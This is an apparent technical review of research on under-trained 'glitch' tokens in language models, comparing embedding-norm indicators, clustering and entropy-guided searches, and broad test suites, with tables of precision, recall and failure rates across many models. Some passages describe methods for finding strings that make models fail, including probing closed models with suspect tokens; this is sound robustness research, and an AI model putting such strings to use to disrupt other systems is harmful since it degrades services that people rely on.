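The two methods agreed best on which tokens the models had never seen. Thirteen of the 256 byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8. Among the 128 byte tokens that serve as pieces of longer characters, exactly these 13 had input norms far below the trained range in all four models. Three other byte values, F1 to F3, are valid but so rare that they never appeared in the 540 MB text sample. In Qwen3.8-27B, their norms were between 0.70 and 0.95, close to those of ordinary tokens and far above the 0.23 of the padding rows. This is evidence that the model saw these bytes in training, even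 though the sample was too small to include them.

Norms were much less useful for ranking tokens that the models had seen. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises by only about 40%, from 0.78 to 1.11, as token frequency increases 30,000-fold, from about one in 180 million to about one in 5,600. It then falls to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens.

This turning point comes earlier in Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, and most byte tokens lie beyond it. A moderately rare token and a very common one can therefore have the same norm, and Zhang and colleagues' method underestimated the frequency of the byte tokens by a factor of 50 to 60. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which has no visible turning point, the two estimates differed by only about 12%. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary but have turning points at different frequencies, so the tokenizer cannot explain the difference.

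How well norms track frequency also depends on whether one measures the input or output embeddings. Among byte tokens, output norms followed frequency moderately well in both Qwen models and in MiniCPM5-2B, but hardly at all in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, where input norms were more informative. Zhang and colleagues had to assume the training mixture because none of the developers had published it, and the embeddings also reflect any training after the main phase. Neither problem affects the 13 impossible bytes, because their frequency is zero under any mixture.

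### Using the indicators to audit tokenizers

A developer who wants to know whether a tokenizer wastes vocabulary space can train a small model with it and inspect the embeddings. Chizhov and colleagues did this for tokenizers of program code. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 15.7 billion tokens and reserved three tokens that never occurred as the reference set R.

Their modified version of BPE favours pairs from varied sources. It multiplies a pair's frequency by the number of programming languages and the logarithm of the number of software projects in which it occurs. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a pair from a single project, like those that produced FHIR, scores zero however often it occurs.

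With ordinary BPE, 640 of the 646 tokens they tested failed Land and Bartolo's prompts, compared with 44 of 646 for the best modified version. The true improvement may be larger, because they tested only 2% of the vocabulary and nearly every candidate failed under ordinary BPE, so many untested tokens may fail too. Consistent with this, they could remove the 2,000 most suspicious tokens from the ordinary vocabulary without making it compress text any worse, while the modified vocabularies began to lose compression after only 100 were removed.

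The audit also found that tokens from few projects tended to look under-trained, and that the number of projects predicted this better than the number of languages. But some tokens from many projects looked under-trained too, including "verride" and "urrent", which are left over from the merging process.

*MUTANT* applies the cosine indicator to two models with tied embeddings and a billion parameters each. Their tokenizers share the first 90% of the vocabulary. One fills the rest with more word fragments, the other with common phrases of several words. The tokenizer with phrases produced far fewer tokens near the unused reference tokens, which suggests that tokenizer's last additions appeared more often in training.

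Tokens added to an existing model need a different check. Developers often give a new token the average of the vectors of its former pieces, so it starts in a sensible position and may look normal even if it never appears in further training. Purason and colleagues therefore measured how far each vector moved during that training and how much its norm changed. They added Estonian tokens to Llama-3.2-3B in two ways. The usual method takes tokens from a separately trained tokenizer, while theirs continues the original tokenizer's merging process. More of the new vectors either barely moved or shrank towards zero with the usual method than with theirs.

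This model's embeddings are tied, so the output gradients should counteract the decay. A token's embedding probably shrinks anyway because these gradients are proportional to pᵢ, the probability the model gives the token, and become too small to oppose the decay once pᵢ is close to zero.

### Why exposure is not behaviour

Land and Bartolo describe the relationship between their indicators and model behaviour as noisy, with errors in both directions. According to the indicators, the marker that opens a text in Jamba v0.1, a model from AI21, clearly occurred in training. Yet the model never gives it a probability above about one in 100 million in the test, presumably because it was never trained to predict the marker. A model that strongly favours English may also fail on a foreign word it has learned, because it keeps producing the English translation.

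Other tokens pass the test but still cause errors in normal use. Copying a string after 19 identical examples is much easier than using it correctly in a sentence, and a probability of 2% is enough to pass.

Even an accurate estimate of how often a token occurred in training leaves out the contexts it occurred in. If Qwen3.8's training data was as large as the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3, the token for a typical byte from the valid part of the upper range occurred about 700 million times. These tokens have normal norms, as that frequency would suggest. But they occurred almost entirely as fragments of rare characters, because common characters have their own tokens. When Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads only bytes, its performance on plain English characters hardly dropped, while its performance on Chinese recovered only after further training on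 several hundred million bytes.

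## How often does a geometric outlier behave normally?

Most geometric outliers behave normally when tested, at least in models with few faulty tokens. Much of this results from how many tokens researchers choose to flag, rather than from how poorly geometry predicts behaviour. Some researchers rank tokens by an indicator, while others flag the tokens nearest the centre of the embedding space or those in a suspect cluster. Depending on the method and the model, the share of outliers that behave normally ranges from almost none to nearly all.

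### The most suspicious 2%

The clearest evidence comes from OLMo v1.7, because Land and Bartolo tested nearly all of its vocabulary as well as its most suspicious tokens. They ran their repetition prompts on 49,575 entries and left out about 700, mostly ones that a prompt can't test properly.

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by input norm | 175 | 818 | 993 |
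| All other tokens | 16 | 48,566 | 48,582 |
| Total | 191 | 49,384 | 49,575 |

Of the 993 tokens that the indicator flagged as outliers, 175 fail, a precision of 17.6%, so more than four in five outliers behave normally. The indicator caught 175 of the 191 tokens that fail, a recall of 91.6%. Among the 48,582 tokens it did not flag, only 16 fail, or about one in 3,000, so an outlier is more than 500 times as likely to fail as an unflagged token.

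Nearly all of the 818 normal outliers result from the 2% cut-off. The vocabulary has only 191 faulty tokens, so a ranking that put all of them at the top would still have flagged 802 normal ones, for a precision of 19.2%. Ranking by input norm flagged only 16 more normal tokens. In any model where fewer than 2% of tokens are faulty, a fixed 2% cut-off will always flag some normal ones.

The normal outliers are also unevenly spread through the ranking. At the lowest scores, every token Land and Bartolo tested failed. Normal tokens appear only at higher scores and become more common towards the cut-off. An extreme outlier in OLMo v1.7 is therefore almost certain to misbehave, while one just inside the 2% cut-off is probably fine. Land and Bartolo chose 2% as a compromise between testing fewer tokens and missing fewer faulty ones.

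In their summary of all the models they tested, Land and Bartolo list 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo v1.7 instead of 175. Their comparison of indicators has 175 for the input norm and 178 for the cosine distance after subtracting the centroid, so the summary probably contains the result for the wrong indicator. With 178, precision would be 17.9% and recall 93.2%.

The share of outliers that pass varies enormously between models.

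| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed as faulty | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 98.6% |
| Command R+ | 5,012 | 75 | 98.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 84.4% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 175 | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 78.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 38.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 17.4% |

Precision depends partly on how many faulty tokens a model has, so it doesn't by itself show how well the indicators work in each model. Pythia's tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, so the model has few faulty tokens, and even the least trained 2% of its vocabulary is mostly trained well enough for the model to copy. Precision would have been 1.4% even if all 14 faulty tokens had been at the top of the ranking.

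High precision can be a sign that many faulty tokens went untested. In Qwen1.5 32B, five out of six tested tokens failed, so the faulty tokens probably continue well past the cut-off. Qwen's developers extended an OpenAI tokenizer from about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000, adding archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that hardly ever occur in text. Gemma 2B also has faulty tokens beyond the cut-off. Tests confirmed 3,161 faulty tokens using the usual cosine indicator and 3,310 after subtracting the centroid, so the usual indicator missed at least 149.

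The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size, but 62% of the outliers fail in the smaller model and only 16% in the larger one. Land and Bartolo don't explain the difference. Larger models may be better at copying tokens that were rare in their training data, and the larger model also has fewer faulty tokens in the Command R and Llama 3 families. But size can't be the whole explanation, because larger models have more faulty tokens in the GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. Llama 2 has 20 in the 7B model and 32 in the 70B model.

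### The same string in different models

GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, so any difference between them must come from the models. Land and Bartolo tested 999 tokens in each model and confirmed 49 as under-trained in GPT-2 Medium, 67 in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J. Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses this tokenizer, had 103. They again attribute the higher numbers in GPT-J and Phi-2 to a mismatch between tokenizer and training data.

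Some strings are faulty in both families, such as " externalToEVA", which is among Land and Bartolo's examples for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. But they confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as faulty only in GPT-J and Phi-2. It may be missing from GPT-2's list because it ranked outside the top 2%, in which case it isn't a geometric outlier there and they never tested it, or because it was an outlier that passed their test. Land and Bartolo don't say which, and only the second explanation would make it an outlier that behaves normally.

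The comparison is also weaker because it uses two different indicators. GPT-2's embeddings are tied and GPT-J's are not, so Land and Bartolo flagged tokens by cosine distance in GPT-2 and by input norm in GPT-J. This difference could explain part of the gap between 49 and 200, although the prompts were the same.

Li and colleagues, who tested spelling and length as well as repetition, also found large differences between models with the same vocabulary. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 shared 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of 34%. The overlap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 65%.

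A string that is faulty in one model is a good candidate for testing in another model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo used this to test closed models, whose embeddings they could not inspect. They put suspect strings from open models that use OpenAI's tokenizer into a Python list named "passwords" and asked OpenAI's models to reformat the list without changing anything. All the models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings. For Claude 2.1 they had only a published tokenizer, so they looked for long tokens that form part of even longer ones, and some of these also caused errors. None of them affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

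### Closeness to the centre

Of the 50 tokens nearest to GPT-J's centroid, 37 were on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens. Li and colleagues tested a coarser measure of closeness to the centre on eight open models, as a baseline for their own method. They divided each vocabulary into 50 clusters with k-means and flagged every token in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space. On average, 30.1% of the flagged tokens were glitch tokens, so about seven in ten behaved normally. The flagged tokens included an average of 24.4% of all the glitch tokens in the vocabulary.

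This is still much better than chance. When Li and colleagues picked half of each vocabulary at random, only 3.2% of the chosen tokens were glitch tokens. Removing common English words from the random selection raised this share to 7.3%. Closeness to the centre therefore provides some information beyond whether a string looks odd.

The figures behind these averages vary widely. The table below gives the share of glitch tokens in each vocabulary, calculated from the number that Li and colleagues' method, GlitchHunter, found and the recall they report for it.

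| Model | Glitch tokens in vocabulary | Precision near the centre | Recall near the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 0.7% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.2% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 4.9% | 60.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 7.2% | 27.4% | 21.9% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 8.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |

In ChatGLM2-6B, tokens in the cluster near the centre are only twice as likely to be glitch tokens as tokens in general. Judging from the reported numbers, this cluster contains about 13,800 tokens, a fifth of the vocabulary, so its members are not unusual. The corresponding cluster in Vicuna 13B has only about 290 tokens, and most of them are glitch tokens. As with the indicators, a small group of extreme outliers predicts abnormal behaviour much more reliably than a large group of mild ones.

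The cluster whose average is nearest the centre can also contain tokens that are far from the centre. If a cluster contained two tokens, at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), its average would be (0, 0), although both tokens lie 5 units away. K-means could therefore flag a scattered group of tokens that have little in common except that they don't fit in any other cluster.

These numbers are best treated as rough. A random half of a vocabulary should contain, on average, half of its glitch tokens, but Li and colleagues report an average recall of only 39% over 100 random draws. That gap is far too large to be chance and suggests some inconsistency in how they counted.

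Li and colleagues' GPT-2 results may compare token positions in one model with failures in another, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with GPT-J and GPT-3. The recall figures for GPT2-small and GPT2-xl both imply exactly 349 glitch tokens, although GPT2-xl has about 18 times as many parameters. Those 349 tokens are only 0.7% of the vocabulary, and GPT2-small should have failed on far more, because it would have struggled to spell out almost any word with hyphens. Li and colleagues compared their results with lists from an earlier part of their study, which covered OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but not GPT-2. Because text-davinci-003 and GPT-2 share a vocabulary, they may have used the text-davinci-003 list for both sizes of GPT-2.

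### Clusters of neighbours

A token can also look suspicious because of its neighbours. When Li and colleagues plotted the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B chat in two dimensions, most of the glitch tokens were close together. GlitchHunter uses this pattern by looking for groups of neighbouring tokens that include glitch tokens.

It begins by building a graph in which each token is linked to its 50 nearest neighbours. A link between close neighbours has a high weight and a link between distant ones a low weight. For token i and its neighbour j, the weight is

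W(i, j) = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two tokens, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale that the method adjusts for each token so that the weights for token i add up to log₂ 50, about 5.6. If ρᵢ is 2 and σᵢ is 0.5, the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, a neighbour at distance 2.5 has 0.37, and one at distance 4 has 0.02. Because σᵢ adapts to each token, tokens in sparse regions also get some strong links.

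The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into clusters whose members are more strongly linked to each other than to the rest. GlitchHunter tests the model on a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster. If the model fails on any of them, GlitchHunter keeps the whole cluster; otherwise it discards the cluster. It then builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until a round discards nothing. Finally, it flags all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

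If 40 of a cluster's 100 tokens are faulty, a sample of five will include at least one faulty token about 93% of the time, so the cluster will probably be kept. If only two are faulty, the sample will include one about 10% of the time, and the cluster will probably be dropped in the first round.

Li and colleagues report that precision averaged 99.4% and recall averaged 63.2% across eight models. Precision was 100% in every model except ChatGLM2-6B, where it was 95.5%. If these numbers are right, hardly any outliers of this kind behave normally.

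But GlitchHunter uses the model's behaviour as well as token positions to decide which tokens to flag. It tests the model in every round and uses the failures to choose between clusters, so its precision shows how well failures among a few tokens predict failures among their neighbours. This link between geometry and behaviour is real, but a researcher with only the embeddings could not use it. The k-means baseline, which flags tokens without testing any, is a fairer measure of how well position alone predicts behaviour.

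The precision is also surprisingly high for the procedure that Li and colleagues describe. In any one round, the procedure would keep a cluster of 100 tokens, half of them normal, about 97% of the time, and the normal tokens would stay in it. Perfect precision in seven models would require their final clusters to contain no normal tokens. Testing every remaining token at the end would achieve this, but Li and colleagues don't mention doing so, and it would also have removed the false positives from ChatGLM2-6B.

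Their explanation for those false positives is also unconvincing. They argue that ChatGLM2-6B's tokens are packed more densely than those of its predecessor, ChatGLM-6B, because it has about half as many in a space with the same number of dimensions. Fewer vectors in the same space should, if anything, be farther apart.

### A retest with very different results

GlitchHunter did far worse when other researchers tested it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, compared it with Land and Bartolo's indicator and a new method on ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. They counted the glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 and first 2,000 candidates.

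| Method | Glitch tokens per 1,000 candidates | Glitch tokens per 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 40.9 | 83.0 |
| Indicator ranking | 553.9 | 885.6 |
| GlitchMiner | 612.0 | 980.1 |

These figures are from the version published at AAAI 2026, and they match the averages of the ten models' results. The 2024 preprint by Wu and colleagues mistakenly gave 93.0 instead of 83.0 for GlitchHunter, although the individual results were the same.

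The indicator's results match the pattern in Land and Bartolo's counts. On average, 45% of the first 1,000 candidates behaved normally. None did in Qwen2.5 7B, but 90% did in Llama 2 7B chat. Candidates further down the ranking were more likely to be normal, with an average of 554 glitch tokens in the first thousand and 332 in the second.

#### How GlitchMiner searches

Wu and colleagues wanted a method that relies on what the model does instead of on a fixed pattern such as small norms. They ask the model to repeat a token and start its answer for it, so that the next token it produces should be the one it was asked to repeat. They then measure how uncertain the model is at that point by calculating the entropy of its predictions:

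H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

If the model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17, using natural logarithms. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is about 1.39. In all ten models, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones.

Calculating the entropy for every token would take as long as testing the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. The search starts from the token with the smallest norm and looks at its 32 nearest neighbours. It calculates the gradient of the entropy, which shows how the entropy would change if the starting token's vector moved slightly in any direction, and uses it to estimate the entropy of each neighbour:

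H(neighbour) ≈ H(start) + gradient · (neighbour's vector − starting vector)

For example, suppose the entropy at the starting token is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1). A neighbour whose vector differs by (0.1, −0.2) has an estimated entropy of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and uses the one with the highest actual entropy as the next starting point.

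This method still depends on the geometry of the embedding space, although Wu and colleagues present it as an alternative to geometric methods. Its estimates are accurate only if entropy changes fairly smoothly from a token to its neighbours. The search found far fewer glitch tokens when candidates could come from anywhere in the vocabulary, and it generally did worse with larger neighbourhoods. It worked about as well from random starting points as from the token with the smallest norm. These results suggest that entropy varies with position and that the search doesn't need to start at an obvious outlier.

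GlitchMiner's advantage over the indicator averages about 11% and comes mostly from certain models. In Llama 2 7B chat, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens in 2,000 candidates and the indicator found 186. In Qwen2 7B, the counts were 1,847 and 1,842. The indicator found more glitch tokens in the first 1,000 candidates for Llama 3.1 8B (664 to 568) and in the first 2,000 for Qwen2.5 7B.

The comparison may also understate how well the indicator works in some models. Wu and colleagues describe the indicator as a search for small norms and do not mention the cosine distance that Land and Bartolo use for models with tied embeddings, such as the Gemma models.

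#### Why the results for GlitchHunter differ so much

Precision was 99.4% in one study and about 4% in another, but the two groups define glitch tokens differently. Li and colleagues count a token if the model fails any one of three tasks. Wu and colleagues test only repetition and count a token only if the model fails with all three of their prompts. A token that the model can repeat but not spell is therefore a glitch token under Li and colleagues' definition but not under Wu and colleagues'.

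The choice of definition makes a big difference to the totals. Tang and colleagues, whose definition is equally broad, classify 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17.2% of its vocabulary, as glitch tokens. Under the stricter definition, no method found more than 1,164 in that model, although nobody tested the whole vocabulary that way. The broad definition also includes many common tokens. Severely under-trained tokens would hardly appear in Alpaca-52k, a widely used set of instructions for training chatbots, but the glitch tokens that Li and colleagues identified made up 3.4% of its text on average.

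Both studies tested Llama 2 7B chat, so we can use it to estimate how much of the gap comes from the definition. Li and colleagues' results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in this model, while Wu and colleagues confirmed at least 532 under a stricter definition. Wu and colleagues adapted one of their three prompts from Li and colleagues, so nearly all of the 532 should be among the 2,300, or about 23% of them. If GlitchHunter flagged only tokens that meet the broad definition, about 230 of every 1,000 should also meet the strict one. Wu and colleagues found 61 per 1,000. The definition can therefore explain a large part of the drop, but not all of it, unless GlitchHunter disproportionately flags tokens that the model can repeat.

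The remaining difference may come from the limit on candidates. GlitchHunter produces an unordered set of tokens after several rounds of testing. For Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the first round tests about 1,600. The whole process used about a quarter as much text as testing every token, or roughly 8,000 tests. If Wu and colleagues counted tokens in the order GlitchHunter tested them, the first 1,000 would be a random sample from all the clusters, taken before the method had discarded any.

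Some of the numbers fit this explanation. GlitchHunter found 41 glitch tokens in its first thousand candidates and 42 in its second, as expected from an unordered list. In Mistral 7B v0.3, it did no better than chance. GlitchMiner's results show that at least 302 of that model's roughly 32,000 tokens are glitch tokens, so 2,000 random tokens would contain about 19 or more. GlitchHunter found 19 in its 2,000 candidates. In the original study, GlitchHunter's final set for Llama 2 7B chat had only about 1,494 tokens, so it could not have supplied 2,000 candidates without some change to the method. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they turned GlitchHunter's clusters into a list.

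They also removed special markers, tokens that do not decode to valid text, and tokens that no text can produce. Li and colleagues do not mention removing these tokens, which fail almost any test and probably lie close together, which would help a method based on clusters. But Llama 2 has too few of them to explain the gap, since their main source is a set of 256 single-byte tokens.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a token in a suspect cluster behaves normally. The 99.4% depends on a broad definition and on repeated tests of the model, while the 4% may come from a search that stopped very early. A better estimate would require running GlitchHunter to the end and applying the strict test to every token it flags.

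### Why an outlier can behave normally

A fixed cut-off explains most of the outliers that behave normally in OLMo v1.7 and Pythia, but there are other causes, including some in the tests themselves.

Developers intend some tokens, such as the marker at the start of a document, to be used only as input. Such a token's output vector is an outlier and the model won't predict the token in a test, yet the model handles it as intended. Land and Bartolo list these tokens among the cases where the indicators are a better guide to behaviour than their test prompts, since the input norm correctly shows that the model has learned to read them.

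Unreachable tokens, such as the emoji tokens in Command R, cause no trouble in practice because no typed text produces them. Researchers usually leave them out of tests, so they aren't counted among the outliers that behave normally.

Land and Bartolo's prompting test may also be too lenient, because a token passes if the model gives it a probability above 1% even once. Wu and colleagues require the right token to be the model's first choice with at least one of their prompts. If the model gives the right token 40% and a wrong one 45% every time, the token passes Land and Bartolo's test but fails Wu and colleagues' test.

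Some of the outliers that count as normal in Land and Bartolo's results would count as faulty under a more demanding test, such as the one Wu and colleagues used. Both groups tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3, though one group may have used the base model and the other a version trained for chat. In Llama 2 7B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 of the 639 most suspicious tokens, or 3%, as faulty. Wu and colleagues tested the 1,000 most suspicious tokens in the chat version, and 10% failed, even though their list extended further into the normal range. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the shares were 8% and 11%.

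Prompts can also be too strict, which makes normal outliers look faulty. Besides translating foreign words, a model may leave out the space at the start of a token, which changes the token but hardly changes the text. Land and Bartolo vary the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts to reduce this problem. Both groups check for one exact token, so a model could fail even if it wrote the right string with two shorter tokens.

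## Do tokens that cause failures always sit in unusual places?

Tokens that cause failures do not always sit in unusual places, although most of those that fail a strict test do. In OLMo v1.7, 16 of the 191 tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's test rank outside the most suspicious 2%. GlitchHunter, which looks for suspect clusters and uses a broader test, found an average of 63% of the glitch tokens. When a test counts any mistake as a failure, far more tokens fail than the most suspicious 2% could contain. Other failures come from combinations of well-trained tokens, and a combination has no row of its own in the embedding table.

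### Testing every token

A search that tests only outliers can't find failures anywhere else. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a new test suite, GlitchQuiz, to test every vocabulary entry in ten models on repetition, spelling and length. Each model got one prompt per task and always chose its most likely next token.

Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens in each vocabulary failed at least one task, compared with the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically confirm. The table shows how the count grows as the definition widens, with the share of the vocabulary in brackets.

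| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task | Share of glitch tokens that fail only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) | 15.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) | 27.2% |
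| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 (9.9%) | 31,040 (12.5%) | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 (10.9%) | 35,261 (14.2%) | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) | 29.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 (11.0%) | 20,444 (13.2%) | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 15,984 (12.4%) | 20,426 (15.8%) | 21.7% |

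Across all ten models, 55% of the glitch tokens fail repetition, 23% pass repetition but fail spelling, and 22% fail only length. If only repetition failures counted as glitch tokens, their average share of the vocabulary would fall from 14.9% to 8.1%, which is still at least eight times the share Land and Bartolo usually confirm.

Many of the length failures probably reflect a model's general weakness at counting characters. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but 5,447 tokens fail only the length test in the 8B model, compared with 2,390 in the 70B model. The 8B model has only 17% more repetition failures. The Gemma models show the same pattern: the smaller one has about twice as many length-only failures but only 8% more repetition failures. A larger model might also learn better vectors for some tokens, but that should reduce its repetition failures too.

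Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how strictly researchers test repetition. Tang and colleagues counted a token as a failure after one wrong answer and found 3,058 failures in Mistral 7B v0.2. Using stricter tests on v0.3, Wu and colleagues confirmed 302, and Land and Bartolo, using the input norm, confirmed 53. The v0.3 counts are minimums because neither group tested the whole vocabulary. Wu and colleagues warn that single-prompt results can depend on the prompt's wording, so some of the 3,058 tokens might pass with a different prompt.

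### Where are the extra failures?

Most of the extra failures can't be extreme outliers because there are too many of them. If 8.1% of a vocabulary fails, the most suspicious 2% of tokens can contain at most a quarter of the failures. With all three tasks, the limit is about 13% of the failures. The remaining failures could still be mild outliers or form their own cluster.

Tang and colleagues do not report norms or positions for their glitch tokens, and no published study appears to have measured them. The high failure rates mean that a 2% cut-off would miss most failures, but without those measurements it is unclear whether the missed tokens have ordinary vectors.

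Wu and colleagues' results are better evidence about position, at least as measured by norm. GlitchMiner found 532 failing tokens in Llama 2 7B chat, but the 2,000 tokens with the smallest norms, about 6% of the vocabulary, include only 186 failing tokens. So at least 346 of the 532, or 65%, have larger norms than those 2,000. The same calculation for Mistral 7B v0.3 gives at least 172 of 302, or 57%.

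Failing tokens with ordinary norms may still be unusual in some other way. GlitchMiner works best when it searches among near neighbours, so these tokens may lie close to one another. Some may also be wrongly flagged, because the test accepts only one exact token.

#### A direct comparison of norms and failures

vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of the documentation for a tool that searches for adversarial prompts, compares low-norm tokens with random ones. Its developers asked two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to repeat or spell tokens using three kinds of prompt. They counted a token as anomalous only if the entropy of the model's prediction was more than three standard deviations above the average for common tokens with every prompt.

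| Tokens tested | Anomalous in the 0.5B model | Anomalous in the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokens used for calibration | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 tokens with the smallest norms | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 random tokens | 0.3% | 0.6% |

These figures don't support the documentation's claim that low-norm tokens are more often anomalous, but they are too weak to rule it out. A rate of 0.3% is about six tokens out of 2,000, and in the larger model the test flagged common tokens more often than either of the other groups.

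The test also misses confident mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B chat to repeat "Mediabestanden", it answered "hello world". If a model assigns high probability to an answer like that, its entropy is low and the test counts the token as normal. This may help explain why vauban's developers found so few anomalies among low-norm tokens, while Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B failed to repeat 1,893 of its 2,000 most suspicious tokens. The smaller Qwen2.5 models also have tied embeddings, for which Land and Bartolo recommend cosine distance instead of norm.

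#### Do the extra failures matter in ordinary text?

If a token fails only because the test is awkward, its vector may not be unusual. Tang and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that many of their glitch tokens cause little trouble in ordinary questions. They gave each of the ten models 3,164 questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token for the model being tested, so most of the glitch tokens must be rare in English text and code.

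Tang and colleagues report the models' original accuracy for 489 of these cases, those where their repair method would replace a token. The models answered 66.1% correctly, compared with about 66.4% expected from their overall accuracy on each benchmark. The comparison is rough because some models contributed more cases than others, but it shows no sign that the glitch tokens made the questions harder.

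The failures are more visible when the task depends on the token itself. Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 random glitch tokens from each of five models and put them into entity names, sentences to copy, and programming code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. They correctly copied only 39.5% of the sentences, which were just 15 to 25 tokens long. Tang and colleagues report no comparison with normal tokens, but copying a short sentence is usually easy, so the glitch tokens probably caused many of these failures.

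Many of these tokens may be moderately rare, so that a model has learned roughly what they mean but not exactly how to write them. Their norms could then look typical, because norm often changes little with frequency among tokens that a model has seen. A researcher could test this by comparing the norms of tokens that fail repetition with those of equally rare tokens that pass.

### Well-trained tokens in unfamiliar pairs

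Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that tokens can cause failures without looking under-trained, in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. They studied "incomplete tokens", partial byte sequences that need a neighbouring token to supply the missing bytes. Such tokens can form when BPE merges bytes without regard to character boundaries.

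Take the phrase "サーミ能". The character "ミ" consists of the three bytes E3, 83 and 9F, but the tokenizer splits the phrase in the middle of it:

| Token | Complete characters | Bytes belonging to "ミ" |
|---|---|---|
| First | サー | E3 83 |
| Second | 能 | 9F |

The second token probably exists because of the common Japanese word "機能" ("function"), whose first character also ends in the byte 9F. The token may therefore have appeared many times in a model's training data, but mostly after the first two bytes of "機". In "サーミ能", it has to complete "ミ" instead.

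Jang and colleagues suggest that incomplete tokens depend too heavily on their neighbours, because only certain tokens can appear next to them and the same leftover byte can belong to characters with unrelated meanings. A model might then handle an incomplete token well in familiar text but fail when it appears next to an unfamiliar token.

#### How they built the pairs

Jang and colleagues sorted incomplete tokens by whether the unfinished character was at the start or the end and by how many bytes it needed. They then paired tokens that could complete each other and kept only the reachable pairs, meaning those an ordinary user could produce by typing the phrase.

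Llama 3.1 has 1,224 incomplete tokens, which form about 71,000 valid pairs. Command R has 2,956, which form almost 1.5 million. Jang and colleagues looked for pairs that were probably missing from a model's training data by choosing phrases that mix writing systems. Mixed scripts are only a rough guide, since Japanese routinely combines several, as "サーミ能" does.

Incomplete tokens are often under-trained, partly because some are left over from the merging process. To separate the effects of incompleteness and poor training, Jang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the half that looked less trained. They then formed as many as 100 improbable pairs per model from the remaining tokens.

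For comparison, they replaced each incomplete token with a complete token that ranked just below it, meaning one that looked very slightly less trained. Each improbable pair therefore had a matching pair with almost the same indicator scores.

#### What happened

Jang and colleagues used four prompts that should lead a model to repeat the phrase, including a direct request to repeat it and a question about its meaning. They counted a failure only if the model didn't repeat the phrase correctly with any of the four. They also tested the improbable phrases with a different tokenization, which split them at character boundaries. For example, "サーミ能" became "サー", "ミ" and "能".

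| Model | Improbable pairs | Matching pairs of complete tokens | Improbable phrases split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In all five models, the improbable pairs failed far more often than the matching pairs. Differences in how well trained the tokens looked can't explain this, because the matching tokens had almost the same scores and ranked slightly lower.

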